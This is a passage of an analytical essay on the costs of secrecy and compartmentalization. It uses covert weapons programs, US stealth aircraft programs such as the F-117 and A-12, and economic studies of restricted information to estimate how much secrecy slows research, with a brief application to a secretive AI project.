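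Reiter writes that Saddam put more resources into the program after the attack. Some of the extra cost must have come from hiding it. For example, Iraq's intelligence service bought equipment covertly, which was probably slower and more expensive than ordering it openly. Iraqi officials at first denied these purchases to inspectors. After seeing copies of their own documents, they said the purchases had been a very small part of the total, according to the United Nations (1997). They had reason to play them down, but if they were right, these purchases can't explain much of the program's cost.

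Nobody gave Saddam an honest review of his nuclear program's results, according to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer's War on the Rocks summary of her book *Unclear Physics* (2016). In 1985, the leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987, they knew they would miss the deadline. They argued and reorganized the program, but none of them told Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil. This backfired, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of the nuclear program.

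Secrecy may have made it easier to mislead Saddam, because no foreign supplier or inspector could contradict the reports. But he also knew nothing about nuclear science, and people were afraid to give him bad news. The officials at Marfino, in Solzhenitsyn's novel, lied to their minister for similar reasons.

Braut-Hegghammer writes that the scientists spent days in endless meetings, blaming each other for delays, so a lack of communication does not seem to have been their main problem. They also did not always know what they were supposed to do, and joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Need-to-know rules could have caused this confusion, but so could a leader who never set clear goals.

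Saddam had forbidden the program to seek help abroad, but Kamil ignored him and bought equipment from Germany and other countries in the late 1980s. With this equipment and the reorganization, the program began to make progress while it was still hidden. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. So bad management and Saddam's rule against foreign help probably caused much of the earlier delay. The rule may have been meant to keep the program secret, since any foreign purchase could have alerted somebody, but Iraq broke it without being caught.

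### Covertness and the other explanations

Montgomery wished Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had compared her cases in a table. The rough table below covers the American and Soviet biological programs and adds Braut-Hegghammer's two nuclear cases, Iraq and Libya.

| Program | Hiding a treaty violation? | Other problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological, to 1969 | No | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganization | Weapons that did not suit the military's needs |
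| Soviet biological, to 1972 | No | Purges, political control of biology | About level with the US by the 1960s, despite a 20-year head start |
| Soviet biological, after 1972 | Yes | Fragmentation, shortages, political interference | Weapons from older agents, none from engineered ones |
| Iraqi nuclear, after 1981 | Yes | Infighting, fear, loss of foreign help | No weapon, but probably only a few years away |
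| Libyan nuclear | Yes | Weak state, too few scientists | Almost no progress in three decades |

Two of the programs performed badly even though they had no treaty violation to hide, so a program can fail without being covert. The hidden programs also differed greatly. Libya's scientists often did not show up for work, and staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they worried that the unstable power supply would break it. These problems would have ruined an open program too.

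Political interference does not explain every failure either. South Africa's secret biological program was completely free from political and military control, and its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the program as a failure, but Hymans points out that it succeeded in its main task, supplying assassination weapons. Hiding may therefore do less harm to a project with modest goals.

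The loss of foreign suppliers and technicians is a better explanation for Iraq's slow progress in the 1980s than formal sanctions, which the United Nations imposed only after the invasion of Kuwait. But the effect of that loss is hard to separate from the effect of secrecy, because a program with nothing to hide could have looked for new partners openly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that these problems make one another worse, and she does not try to assign covertness a share of the blame. Her argument is plausible, since a bad director, for instance, can stay in charge longer when no outsider sees the results. But if she is right, covertness should also do less damage to a program with good managers, skilled staff and plenty of money, and a leading AI company could have all three.

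Her point about hands-on skill may also apply less to AI. She stresses that written instructions are unreliable for work with living organisms, which change and react to how people handle them. Computer code can be copied exactly, so a team that had to move could take its programs along intact. An AI project could still lose the unwritten judgment about which experiments to try.

### How long they stayed hidden

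The Soviet program ran for almost 17 years after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention before its first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in March 1989. British and American intelligence officials questioned him at length. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 20 years after the signing, and ordered the work to stop. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, puts the program's staff at 65,000.

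This is a serious counterexample to Baker, Kulp and colleagues' premise that large groups find it hard to keep such a secret. But many of the 65,000 were support staff who may have known little. Soviet citizens also could not easily leave the country or talk to foreign reporters, and no inspector ever had the right to interview them.

Iraq hid its weapons program from inspectors for about ten years. They learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let them in. That September and October, they obtained a large collection of documents about the program, which Iraq had code-named Petrochemical Project 3. According to the IAEA account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force, held them for about six hours, and later admitted removing some.

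These periods are longer than the invented example near the start would suggest. In that example, a compartmentalized project had a 2% risk of exposure each month, which would give it about a 9% chance of staying hidden for ten years and less than a 2% chance of staying hidden for 17. The real risks were probably lower, though two famous cases are a poor sample.

Montgomery asked whether governments should let their enemies waste money on weapons so hard to make. In the late 1970s, he notes, the United States allowed the export of lasers to Iran, knowing that Iran was studying how to enrich uranium with them, because American officials thought the method would not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this approach, even though her own research shows how much hiding can hinder a program. She argued that a government would have to be sure the project could not succeed, and that American intelligence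 has a poor record of judging biological programs. Leaving a hidden program alone also gives it the stability it needs to build skill. She prefers inspections, which can disrupt the work even when they don't uncover it. Iraq's nuclear program supports her caution, because it was starting to overcome its problems when Saddam invaded Kuwait.

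## American special access programs for aircraft

The United States developed its first stealth aircraft in programs it did not admit existed, although no treaty banned the aircraft and no inspectors were looking for them. Lockheed built the F-117 attack plane this way and flew it in under three years. The Navy developed its stealth bomber, the A-12 Avenger II, under similar secrecy, and the government cancelled it in January 1991 before the builders had finished a plane.

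### How special access works

Both were special access programs. Ordinary classification has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and an agency head can add special access rules when the safeguards for the upper two are not enough. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States*, a lawsuit the A-12's builders brought after the cancellation, Judge Hodges (1996) notes that agencies grant this access sparingly and by need-to-know, a term they do not all define in the same way.

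Some of these programs are unacknowledged, so people need approval even to learn that they exist. An engineer who has not been told about a program cannot request its data, just as the CIA's analysts never requested photographs they had not heard of.

Even after people have a Top Secret clearance, the program therefore vets them again, briefs them and puts them on its own access list. They have to work in separate secure rooms on separate computers. Auditors, lawyers and cost analysts need access too, and the program either waits for them to get it or does without them. Getting the clearance is already slow, and in 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

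A secret program's separate facilities can include an entire airfield. The Air Force based the F-117 at a remote one near Tonopah, Nevada. For years it let the planes fly only at night, and it flew the crews in each week from the Las Vegas area, where their families lived.

Separate administration can also make security worse. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) reports that Lockheed managed documents well in its regular classified programs, which government security inspectors visited twice a year, but badly in its special access program. GAO's *Information Security* (1986) describes a "carve-out" contract, which the usual inspectors did not cover. The military had its own security officer at the plant, but the officer had too much other work and too little experience to keep track of the documents.

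### Lockheed's Skunk Works

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design group in Burbank, California, during the Second World War and ran it until 1975. In late 1954 the CIA ordered the U-2, a spy plane that could cross the Soviet Union above the reach of its air defenses. Johnson promised to have it flying in eight months and met that deadline with a few dozen engineers. The first 20 airframes cost about $19 million, less than the original contract price of $22.5 million. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956.

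Ben Rich succeeded Johnson and won the contract for Have Blue, two small test planes that would show whether flat, angled surfaces could hide an aircraft from radar. Lockheed's machinists went on strike before the first one was finished, and a small crew of managers and engineers completed it. The F-117 combat aircraft followed Have Blue.

| Aircraft | Start of development | First flight | Months | Cost in dollars of the time |
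|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | December 1954 | August 1955 | 8 | About $19 million for 20 airframes |
| Have Blue | April 1976 | December 1977 | 20 | Roughly $40 million for two test planes |
| F-117 | November 1978 | June 1981 | 31 | About $6.6 billion for the whole program, including 59 production planes |
| Navy A-12 | January 1988 | Never (planned for June 1990) | 29 planned | About $3.9 billion, with no plane finished |

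The F-117 first flew about a year later than planned, and by then Lockheed needed a workforce of thousands. The first production plane crashed on takeoff in 1982 because someone had wired its controls wrongly. But the F-117 was in service by October 1983, five years after the contract, which is fast for a new kind of combat aircraft.

Johnson wrote down 14 rules for running a project. In the best known, he told managers to restrict the number of people involved "in an almost vicious manner" and to use perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the usual staff. A staff that small can keep a secret without being divided into compartments, so each person can know most of the project. Johnson kept his engineers close to the shop floor, so a mechanic who couldn't make a part fit could fetch the person who had drawn it. Other rules gave the project manager almost complete control, kept reports to a minimum,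 and called for daily contact with a small office on the customer's side. One required a monthly review of both spending to date and the projected final cost.

Most of these rules would speed up an open project too. Secrecy may even have helped Johnson get his way, because it gave him a respectable reason to keep officials out. Comparing the Skunk Works with an ordinary aircraft program is therefore a poor way to judge how much secrecy hindered it.

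The Skunk Works also kept learning from outside research while keeping its own work secret. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist there, based his method for predicting how an angled shape reflects radar partly on work that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow.

Compartmentalization nearly excluded Lockheed, which went on to build the first stealth aircraft, from early stealth research. In the mid-1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked several companies to study aircraft that would be hard to detect on radar. It left out Lockheed, which had not built a fighter in years. The DARPA staff running the study did not know how much Lockheed had learned about avoiding radar from its spy planes, because that work belonged to the CIA. Lockheed's Ben Rich found out about the study, got the CIA's permission to show DARPA the results of that work, and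 persuaded DARPA to let the company take part.

### Did the A-12's builders lack stealth knowledge?

The A-12 had to evade radar and land on an aircraft carrier. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a ceiling price of just under $4.8 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that three years later the plane was at least $1 billion over budget, 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months late. By then the contractors estimated the final development cost at $5.4 billion and the Navy estimated it at $7.5 billion, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*. Pentagon cost analysts thought $10.6 billion was more likely, including the government's own costs.

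The builders blamed part of this on compartmentalization. When they signed the contract, Lockheed had already built the F-117 and Northrop was well into developing the B-2 bomber, both for the Air Force. The builders told the court that the government had learned from those planes, by trial and error, which approaches worked, but had not shared this knowledge. They said they had spent a great deal of money rediscovering techniques they needed, including those for estimating weight and making parts from composite materials. They eventually got access to both programs, but in their view it came too late.

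The builders had some reason to expect access to B-2 technology earlier. John Lehman, who was Secretary of the Navy when the program began, testified that everyone had assumed the Navy would get "full and unimpeded access to all of the B-2 technology". He thought of the A-12 as a miniature B-2 and expected Northrop's data to save an enormous amount of wind tunnel time. If the builders were right, the A-12 is close to a textbook case of how withholding information between secret programs can harm them.

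The government responded in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, filed when the dispute reached the Supreme Court. General Dynamics had designed its own stealth aircraft in the 1970s, and it hired Lockheed as a subcontractor because it considered Lockheed's help critical. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas told the Navy that their team had real experience with stealth, and they did not make their bid conditional on access to other programs. When they reported the overrun in June 1990, they asked for more time, more money and easier specifications, but according to the brief, they did not say that a lack of access was holding them back.

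Excess weight was the problem that hurt the builders most. Before they signed, the Navy warned them that they had underestimated the plane's weight by thousands of pounds. They rejected the Navy's figures and put off a more accurate and expensive estimate until after the award, largely for business reasons. Within six months their own engineers had confirmed that the design was several thousand pounds too heavy. Data from the B-2 might have convinced them sooner, or shown them how to make the plane lighter, but the Navy had already given them a roughly correct estimate.

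The brief is also advocacy, and it does not rule out the builders' claim. A Lockheed engineer helping with the A-12 presumably could not repeat what colleagues had learned on the F-117, since that was a separate special access program. Northrop's team, which knew the most about stealth, bid $563 million more than the builders for the same job. The builders took this as a sign that Northrop knew how hard the work would be. The Navy's analysts attributed most of the gap to inflation assumptions, bidding strategy and how each team divided its business. The builders had also cut their bid to 7.5% below their own cost estimate, which better information about composites would not have prevented.

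No court decided who was right, because the evidence was secret. Hodges refused to try the claim in 1996, partly because secrets had already leaked in the lawsuit. The builders' lawyers had not learned which subjects were off limits, so they twice asked senior officials questions that drew out classified answers. Hodges's explanation included a classified appendix that neither side's lawyers could read. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that neither party should get relief on such a claim and left both where they were before the suit, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. Later that year, the Federal Circuit (2011) observed that the trial court had never directly addressed the government's argument that it had no duty to share highly classified knowledge. The companies and the Navy settled in 2014.

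Contractors also kept information from each other for competitive reasons. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were partners on the A-12 but were on rival teams competing to build the Air Force's next fighter. A Pentagon analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each company had technology that could have helped the A-12 but would not share it with the other. An unclassified program with the same two companies would have had the same problem.

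They also allowed only nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal, and neither company had enough experience with the composites the plane needed. Their contract called for a first flight in about the time the F-117 took, but their plane also had to survive carrier landings, and no demonstrator like the F-117's Have Blue had tested the idea first. Because the price was fixed, the companies had to pay for every unexpected problem themselves, which gave them a reason not to report it. These causes seem sufficient to explain why the aircraft was late and expensive. Missing stealth data probably made things worse, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

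### What secrecy did to oversight

There is better evidence that secrecy kept the A-12's troubles from people who could have recognized them. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) describes a Pentagon office that routinely checked the cost reports of large contracts and often spotted overruns before the military services admitted them. Abba was the office's senior analyst. The office could not check the A-12 because the program was too highly classified.

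On March 26, 1990, more than two years into the contract, the head of the office, Gaylord Christle, first got access to the A-12's monthly reports. He compared them with the records of earlier aircraft at the same stage. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), he concluded within a day or two that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. The analysis required experience with many other programs but no secret knowledge of stealth.

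Other checks failed in smaller ways. Aviation Week (1990) reports that Navy headquarters never got a standard performance report on the A-12 because the software for preparing it ran on a computer in a building without the right clearance. In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to hand over their notes for a security review when they left. The company lost one set, then decided that the notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

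But people with access had already warned of cost overruns. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by $200 million, but the program manager gave his superiors a lower figure. In October a draft budget paper by the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun. Officials withdrew the paper after the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems and that officials had failed to use them properly. One admiral kept bad cost news from a superior who was about to approve the next stage.

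Betti heard Christle's estimate on April 4, 1990, and did not press it. Later that month Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress the program was in good shape. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more planes for $1.2 billion, and the next day the builders told the Navy they could not meet the schedule, the price or some of the specifications. Betti later explained that he had seen Christle as "a new kid on the block." This was poor judgment, but secrecy contributed to it, since Christle was new to the A-12 only because the rules had kept him out.

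Eleven months passed between the Navy analyst's first warning in July 1989 and the builders' admission in June 1990. If the Pentagon had cancelled the plane that much sooner, it might have avoided about $1.2 billion of spending. The contractors had spent $3.88 billion by the time of the cancellation, according to the Supreme Court's opinion as quoted by Courthouse News, or about $108 million for each month of the contract. The estimate assumes that spending was even and that officials would have acted on the warning, which those with access in 1989 were not willing to do. The delay wasted money on a failing project but did not slow the engineering, since opening the books to Christle earlier would not have made the plane lighter.

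Outside auditors had not foreseen the problem either. In *Special Access Programs*, a 1989 report for GAO, Phillips and Sapp wrote that the Pentagon was generally getting better at following its own oversight rules for such programs. The Navy's inquiry into the A-12 later recommended fixing any oversight gaps that security requirements had caused.

### Official reviews of the cost

The most direct official judgment on special access predates stealth aircraft. A Defense Science Board (1970) task force concluded that special access limits were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs". The physicist Frederick Seitz led the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had spent much of his career on secret weapons. They worried mainly that special access would leave too few good scientists working on a problem. They pointed out that during the Second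 World War most of the best American scientists worked full-time on classified defense research, so a closed project could assemble a wide range of talent, as Los Alamos did. By 1970 most of the best scientists were outside defense work or only loosely connected with it.

The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by as much as 90%. It wanted research and early development to be mostly open, with secrecy reserved for detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. It also advised the Pentagon not to count on keeping vital information from rivals for more than a year. To support its case for openness, it noted that the American lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. The example is suggestive, but both fields had a large potential civilian market, unlike stealth bombers.

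The F-117 is a fair counterexample. It was a technically difficult program with special access limits, and it worked. The Air Force also kept the aircraft's existence officially secret until 1988, a decade after the contract. The task force had studied only one special access program in any detail, Eighth Card, and thought the limits should never have applied to it. It measured neither the financial cost of security nor any delays, so its conclusion is only the opinion of experienced people.

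In 1997 a congressional commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published a much broader review of government secrecy. It reported that many people inside the government still thought the system classified too much and failed to protect the most important secrets. Each unnecessary secret takes guards and paperwork that an important one could have had. But the review covers classification in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many months special access adds to an aircraft's development.

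### Walls around a team and walls between teams

The Skunk Works and the A-12 suggest that it matters a great deal where a compartment's boundaries are drawn. Johnson's compartment held a complete team with the skills to design and build the whole aircraft. Its members could talk to one another, and their customer was inside with them. The A-12's builders faced several barriers at once. Knowledge they wanted was held in two Air Force programs, their partner was also their rival, and the analysts best able to judge their costs could not read the reports. Compartmentalization should do little harm to a small team that already has everything it needs, but it can do a lot of harm to one that depends on another team's results.

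This also fits the near miss with DARPA. The Skunk Works was fast once it had the stealth contract, but it almost failed to get the contract because of secrecy between two customers. It also explains why it gets harder to keep secrets within one team as a project grows. A team of a few dozen people can include everyone who matters to a spy plane's airframe. A carrier bomber needed two large companies, many suppliers and two military services, so some of the people involved were always going to be outside the team.

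Two cases can't establish the distinction, though, especially these two. The Skunk Works is famous for its successes, but it also had failures under the same rules. In the late 1950s it worked on Suntan, a spy plane fueled by liquid hydrogen, until the Air Force gave up on it. Its D-21 drone flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971 and never brought back usable film. Northrop's B-2 team had its own stealth experience and full access to its own program, but the plane was still late and extremely expensive, so having a complete team inside a secret program is evidently not enough to ensure success.

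The A-12 is also an unusual case, known in detail because Congress investigated it and its builders spent two decades in court. A secret program that lost a year solving a problem another program had already solved, and then delivered a decent aircraft, would probably never attract such attention. The Pentagon may also keep a failed program secret long after it ends. A fair test would compare the schedules of all special access programs, including the unremarkable ones, with those of similar open programs.

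## Studies that measured what restricted information does to invention

Economists have measured how restricting information affects ordinary science by studying several natural experiments from the past century. In each, an event cut some researchers off from information but not others like them, for reasons that had little to do with how good they were. The best evidence comes from studies of secret patents, wartime journals, human genes and laboratory mice, in which losing access typically reduced later work by roughly a sixth to a third. These restrictions all separated countries or organizations, though, not colleagues. Experiments with small groups of volunteers come closer to restrictions within a team, and in some of them people solved hard problems better when they communicated less.

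### Finding a fair comparison

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, or about one in 25. From 1942 to 1944, it did this to between a quarter and a third of applications in computing and communications, which included radar. Applicants could not appeal, and anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked up to two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) asked how much later invention these orders prevented.

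Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not just compare secret patents with public ones. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross instead made use of the government's decision to lift nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on November 30, 1945. By then, an application from 1940 could have been secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class. He then checked whether the secret ones did relatively better as the period of secrecy got shorter.

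Among firms and inventors who were not working for the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such trend among the thousands of applications that officials reviewed but did not make secret, so secrecy is the likely cause. Citations are a rough measure, however, because patent examiners supplied most of them. A citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

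*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) addresses a similar problem with human genes. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included about 1,700 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled these genes by contract until the public project sequenced them, which took up to two years. Academics could use the data for noncommercial research but could not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a license for any product.

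From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. That gap exaggerates the harm, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams also followed individual genes before and after Celera lost control of them. In a third test, she compared the Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those it sequenced in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which year the project sequenced it, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. Taking the tests together, she estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

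Restrictions on laboratory animals had an effect of about the same size. The chemical company DuPont held rights that restricted the use of certain genetically engineered mice, until agreements involving the US National Institutes of Health made it easier for scientists to use them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on other engineered mice, before and after the change, and found that research on the affected mice increased significantly. Williams reports that a 2008 draft of this work put the rise in citations at 20 to 40%, which means the restrictions had been preventing about 17 to 29% of the citations that would otherwise have occurred.

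### Losing access to the best research

The First World War is a better test of the effect of information alone, because it cut scientists off from each other's journals and conferences, and these scientists usually had no license to negotiate or product to sell. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian scientists until 1926.

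*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. It is more likely that scientists didn't know about the new work than that they refused to cite it for political reasons, because citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately.

Some fields had relied on research from enemy countries much more than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to countries that would become enemies, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published an estimated 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on enemy research, and their estimated loss was 55% relative to scientists who had cited leading work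 only from their own country.

Iaria and colleagues tested several other ways the war could have disrupted science. Their results held up when they accounted for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. By 1927 the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the scientists who had depended on enemy research had still not recovered by 1930. They may have fallen too far behind to catch up, or something else about their fields may have changed.

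Losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers did the most harm, with an estimated effect at least twice as large as that of losing the top 3% or 5%. Scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output in absolute terms as those below the median, though they also had more output to lose. If compartments work the same way, keeping one important result from a few of the best scientists may do much more harm than keeping most reports from most people.

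### Delay or permanent loss

Gross found that secrecy mostly delayed later work rather than preventing it. Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap faded for inventions filed after that. He describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than forgotten ideas.

Williams measured the delay more directly by comparing the Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups, but they continued to know less about the traits and diseases linked to the genes released later. Her data are consistent with a permanent lag of one year, but they don't prove that each year of restriction delays research by exactly one year.

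If she is right, a temporary restriction on information delays research by about as long as the restriction lasts. A group that waits six months for a colleague's result would be about six months late with the work that depends on it, or less if it could work out the result itself. After that it could proceed at normal speed. The restriction would do more damage if the group spent those months building something that the missing result would have shown to be useless.

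### Lost knowledge and lost profits

Three of the four natural experiments restricted what people could do with information as well as what they could learn. Gross found that firms with a high share of secret applications became less likely to patent in the affected technologies until at least 1960. He cannot tell whether they stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Either way, they had a good business reason to avoid a field where the government might hold up their next product.

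Du Pont's product catalogs suggest how much business was at stake. Gross searched them for new chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of such terms normally appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. A salaried engineer in a compartmentalized laboratory doesn't lose sales to secrecy, so effects that depend on profit should be weaker there.

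The same problem affects the estimate for Celera's genes. Anyone could look at the draft genome, and Williams thinks the difficulty of negotiating licenses discouraged research. But *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or investment. Celera's terms, such as the ban on passing on the data, may have done more harm than ownership.

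Government contractors, who did research for the war effort, are the group in these studies most like staff in a secret program. Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations to their patents. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which suggests that secrecy does much less harm when people can get exceptions, as Feynman and Segrè did at Oak Ridge. But contractors also had the government as a customer, so they had a reason to keep developing inventions they couldn't sell to anyone else. Gross's results don't show which of these differences explains the finding.

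The secrecy orders did keep the inventions out of public view. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and millions of scanned books. Before 1945, these words spread no faster than new words from public patents, and then their use jumped when the government lifted the orders. So the wartime government got some secrecy in return for the lost inventions, although the word counts can't show whether enemy spies learned of the secret inventions anyway.

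### Why separate groups can keep more approaches alive

Economists and sociologists have also studied how groups solve problems when their members can see more or less of each other's work. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated people working on a complex problem, where the less successful copied the more successful. Groups that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run.

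A complex problem is like a landscape with many hills, where greater height means a better solution. Climbers in thick fog can tell only which way is up. If they all have radios, everyone will join whoever is highest after ten minutes, and they will all finish on the same hill, which may be a low one. Without radios, they climb different hills, so it is more likely that someone reaches the top of the highest. But the others benefit only if that person eventually tells them where to go.

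Derex and Boyd tested this with 144 people in Montpellier, France, in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Groups of six played a computer game in which they combined three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. Two opening combinations tied for the highest score, and each unlocked a new ingredient and a separate path of further discoveries. Moving along a path raised a player's score, so going back to try the other one meant giving up points. But to get past the third discovery on either path, players had to combine it with the third discovery from the other.

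In 12 of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after each of the 72 rounds. The other 12 groups started as three separate pairs. After 36 rounds, individual players began visiting other pairs for three rounds at a time, taking what they knew with them.

None of the fully connected groups made both of the third discoveries, while 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to combine them. If the two kinds of group had been equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups were ahead early, but on average they stopped improving on their best remedy after 35 rounds, about halfway through the game. When someone found a useful new ingredient, other players usually adopted it within two rounds, so one lucky discovery could lead the whole group down the same path.

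The five partly connected groups that failed show the limits of separation. In three of them, all the pairs followed the same path. Chance alone would produce about that many, since three pairs choosing by coin flip would all agree a quarter of the time, or in 3 groups out of 12. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but visits showed the weaker pairs a better remedy, and they switched before their own approach had produced anything worth combining.

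Without visits between pairs, a pair that stayed on one path would have been stuck at the third discovery. Separation kept both paths in use, but the groups benefited only because players later carried discoveries from one pair to another. A need-to-know rule that never allows such visits would keep the variety but lose most of the benefit. A manager who saw everyone's results could still pick the best remedy, and one who understood the game well enough might notice that two remedies would work well together.

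This game was almost ideal for showing the advantage of separation, because it had two paths that players eventually had to combine. Derex and Boyd note that an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite. There, players searched a map for the best spot and could jump to any point on it, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could find a better one with a single lucky guess. Derex and Boyd also warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory can lose skills and tend to invent more slowly. *Divide and conquer*, a 2018 follow-up by Derex, Perreault and Boyd, states in its subtitle that intermediate levels of fragmentation work best.

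### Working alone and then comparing notes

If both constant contact and complete isolation cause trouble, groups might do best by alternating between them. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the classic puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' answers all the time, some saw them only in certain rounds, and some never did.

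Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average answers were about as good as those of people in constant contact. These groups improved most in rounds when they saw their partners' answers after a period apart. Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium at Los Alamos partly resembled this arrangement, though his scientists could also talk between meetings.

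*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), the experiment closest to a divided research team, used larger groups. It arranged 16 people in different networks and gave them a complex problem that required collecting facts and proposing explanations. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also tend to be in contact with each other, people gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. A compartment whose members all talk to each other is a tight cluster, so they may divide up the search for facts well and then all settle on the same explanation, with nobody outside able to challenge it.

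*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can not only copy each other but also combine their perspectives to find solutions that none of them could reach alone. In the model, networks that spread information slowly perform better when people mostly copy, while highly connected networks perform better when people mostly collaborate. Highly connected groups can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. Fermi's explanation of Feynman's calculation at Los Alamos was collaboration, and keeping the two men apart would have prevented it without preserving any rival approach.

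The natural experiments also show that separating researchers does not always make their work more varied. Murray and colleagues found that easier access to the mice brought in new researchers and led to more diverse research. Sharing a research tool such as a mouse lets more people try more things, while showing them a finished answer encourages them to copy it. The First World War increased variety in one sense, since the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. But the scientists who had lost the most access still published less, so the added variety did not make up for the work they could no longer read.

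### From separate organizations to colleagues

Applying any of these numbers to a laboratory with internal compartments is risky. Williams measured how much research the restricted genes lost, but some of that effort may have gone to other genes, since biologists who found Celera's terms annoying were free to switch. An engineer assigned one part of a weapon can't switch to an easier part, so the same loss of information could delay the project more. But a laboratory has a director who wants the work finished and can order two groups to talk, whereas nobody could order German and American chemists to talk in 1917.

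The amount of information restricted also matters. American biochemists lost access to countries that had supplied about a third of the leading research they cited, but they could still talk to everyone in their own department. A compartmentalized engineer might be able to read every foreign journal but not talk to the group down the hall whose design has to fit their own. Losing the journals could be worse for a theorist, but someone building half of a machine almost certainly has more need of information about the other half.

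In the experiments where separation helped, every group worked on the whole problem. Secret programs more often give each group a different part, so there are no competing approaches for isolation to preserve. Separation should therefore help mainly when a program runs rival teams, like the two gun design bureaus in Perm, and lets them compare results while there is still time to use them.

None of these studies gives a usable estimate of the effect of secrecy between teams in the same firm or laboratory. The experiments on networks come closest, but they used puzzles that take minutes or hours, and they measured how good the answers were, not how many months a project lost. A direct study would need to compare teams doing similar work inside one organization, where some teams gained or lost access to their colleagues' results for reasons unrelated to their ability. It would also need to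 follow them long enough to see what they finished.

### How large a slowdown the numbers support

A team that produces a third less each year needs 50% more time to do the same work. The table applies this conversion to each natural experiment, assuming that the loss the study measured affected a whole project.

| What researchers lost | Measured loss | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
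| Easy access to DuPont's mice (2008 draft) | 17–29% of citations | 20–40% |
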